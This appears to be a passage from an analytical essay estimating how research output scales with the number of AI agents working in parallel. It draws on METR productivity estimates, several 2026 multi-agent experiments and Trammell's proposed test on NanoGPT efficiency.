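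Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated how much more research these contributors were getting done.

He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helped only with coding. In the simplest version of his model, eight times as much code raises a researcher's total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This factor changes by less than 3% across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

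These figures assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote more code per task when they could use AI, by a rough central estimate 1.83 times as many lines. Adjusting for this lowers the factor to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

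Research also needs compute. Kwa uses a formula suggested by Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. By this formula, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive but have no additional compute make progress only 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa's calculation includes no loss from parallel work, yet treating code as the research input would give a λ of about 0.27, because code output rises eightfold while the pace of research rises 1.8-fold. The 0.27 is coding's share of research time (one half) multiplied by labor's share of progress (0.55). A study that relies on code output could find a very low λ for the same reason, even if working in parallel made researchers no less productive.

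Kwa's figure of 2.8 is also a gain in serial speed, so it can't be used to estimate λ. Achieving the same gain by hiring would take 4.4 times as many researchers if λ is 0.7 and 32 times as many if λ is 0.3.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

AI agents make direct experiments possible, because a developer can run different numbers of copies of the same agent on the same problem. The best measure is how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. If four agents reach it in half the time one agent needs, λ is 0.5. The difficulty parameter β doesn't affect this comparison, because both teams have to make the same improvements.

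Many experiments instead compare results after a fixed time, so their results depend on β as well as λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and one agent doubles a program's efficiency in a day. In a day, four agents would make the program 3.3 times as efficient if β is 0.5, 3 times if β is 1, and 2.5 times if β is 3.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares a single agent with four agents working in parallel on four tasks. The four agents did better on three of them, including a programming contest problem on which their average best score was 21% higher. They did no better than the single agent on nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve the training of a small language model.

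Converting either number into an exponent requires knowing how long one agent would have needed to match the four. A 21% higher score implies a λ of 0.5 if one agent would have needed twice as long to reach it, and a λ of 1 if it would have needed four times as long. The four agents improved their score on the contest problem by only 1.2% in the second half of their budget, so one agent might have needed a very long time to catch up. On the language model task, one agent and four agents may both have run out of ideas, in which case their equal final results don't show whether the four reached that result sooner.

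Independent attempts have another drawback as a measure of λ. If agents never share what they learn, adding agents improves the best result mainly by giving more chances of a lucky one, and each additional chance adds less than the last. With the exponentially distributed payoffs from the discussion of research taste, the implied exponent falls from 0.47 for the first tenfold increase in attempts to 0.25 for the next.

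Communication should reduce this loss, but the results are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, agents that communicated scored 13% higher than independent ones on one task and slightly lower on the contest problem. The communicating agents' gains also leveled off after a while, and in one test another 30 proposals from each agent added only 1.4%.

Getting the agents to discard their accumulated work sessions and start afresh helped them past these plateaus, so the slowdown came at least partly from how they used their memory. An analyst who saw only the scores could easily have blamed it on too many agents or a shortage of good ideas.

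How agents divide up the work matters too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes agents that share their experience and take on specialized research roles. On seven combinations of task and AI model, their programs ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those written by independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those written by agents that shared experience but had no specialized roles. Because 33.9% is larger than 27.5%, sharing without roles must have done worse than not sharing in at least one case.

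Poor coordination can even eliminate the benefit of parallel work. In one *ResearchGym* (2026) test, an agent that could run several training jobs at once started three, mistook their empty logs for a failure, and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. It got worse results than when it ran jobs one at a time. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compares a single agent, parallel subagents, and a team of expert agents under fixed time budgets. The expert team was more fragile because several agents wrote the same code, but it was better suited to complex redesigns when it had more time.

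A well-organized team can appear to perform far better than any plausible λ would imply. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents formed three teams to improve the training of a GPT model, working separately on its architecture, training schedule and optimizer. They reached a given level of performance in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. Each experiment was a five-minute training run on one chip.

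The implied exponent depends on how many chips the teams had. If they shared one chip, the single agent's training runs would have taken 1.9 times as long as theirs, and λ would be 0.59, counting three teams as three times the labor. If each team had its own chip, their runs would have taken about an hour, compared with nearly five and a half hours for the single agent, and λ would be about 1.5. That high value would partly reflect better choices of experiment, which a single agent might learn to make.

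Robotics experiments have the same complication. *ENPIRE* (2026) gives each coding agent its own robot and lets agents copy or merge each other's successful methods. Adding agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a reliable way of controlling the robots. This is the right kind of measurement, but it combines the returns to labor and equipment, so λ for labor alone could be much lower.

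*AIRA_2* (2026) has the design that comes closest to measuring λ. It compares one, two, four and eight subagents over 72 hours and fits a curve for how performance depends on both their number and the time. Such a curve can be used to calculate how much extra time has the same effect as adding subagents. For example, if two subagents achieve in one day what one achieves in 1.6 days, λ is about 0.7. However, the curve has a form in which performance approaches perfection as the number of subagents grows, however little time they have. This rules out Trammell's ceiling by assumption, and eight subagents are too few to test that assumption.

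### Trammell's proposed test

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents a well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, more efficient. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before they begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. He stresses that the experiment has to separate the losses from parallel work from the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

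Researchers could do this by recording how long each population takes to reach the same target. The table shows what they would see if one agent needed 100 hours. The last column assumes that at most 100 agents can usefully work together.

| Agents | Hours at λ = 0.3 | Hours at λ = 0.5 | Hours at λ = 0.7 | Hours at λ = 0.5 with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
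| 100 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 10 |

Researchers would have to test populations of 10 and 100 agents as well as 1 and 1,000, because a λ of 0.3 and a ceiling at 100 agents give similar times if only the smallest and largest populations are compared. They would also have to repeat each run many times, since one lucky idea could make any population look good. Finally, they would have to run the whole experiment both with a fixed number of chips and with chips that increase along with the agents, or they could mistake a shortage of compute for a loss from parallel work.

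Nobody appears to have run the full test. The nanochat comparison uses a similar problem but goes up to only four agents, and *AIRA_2* goes up to only eight. Trammell says the limits on parallel research have barely been studied.

A good version of this test could show whether λ is closer to 0.3 or 0.7 for today's agents on this problem, and whether it stays constant up to a thousand agents. That would be much better evidence than modellers have now. But λ could be lower for frontier research, because frontier training runs can take months, while NanoGPT experiments are short and have a clear score. The test also couldn't show how quickly the ceiling would rise with much more capable AI systems. Researchers could get some idea by repeating the test with each new generation of agents and checking whether the point where extra agents stop helping rises as fast as the agents improve.
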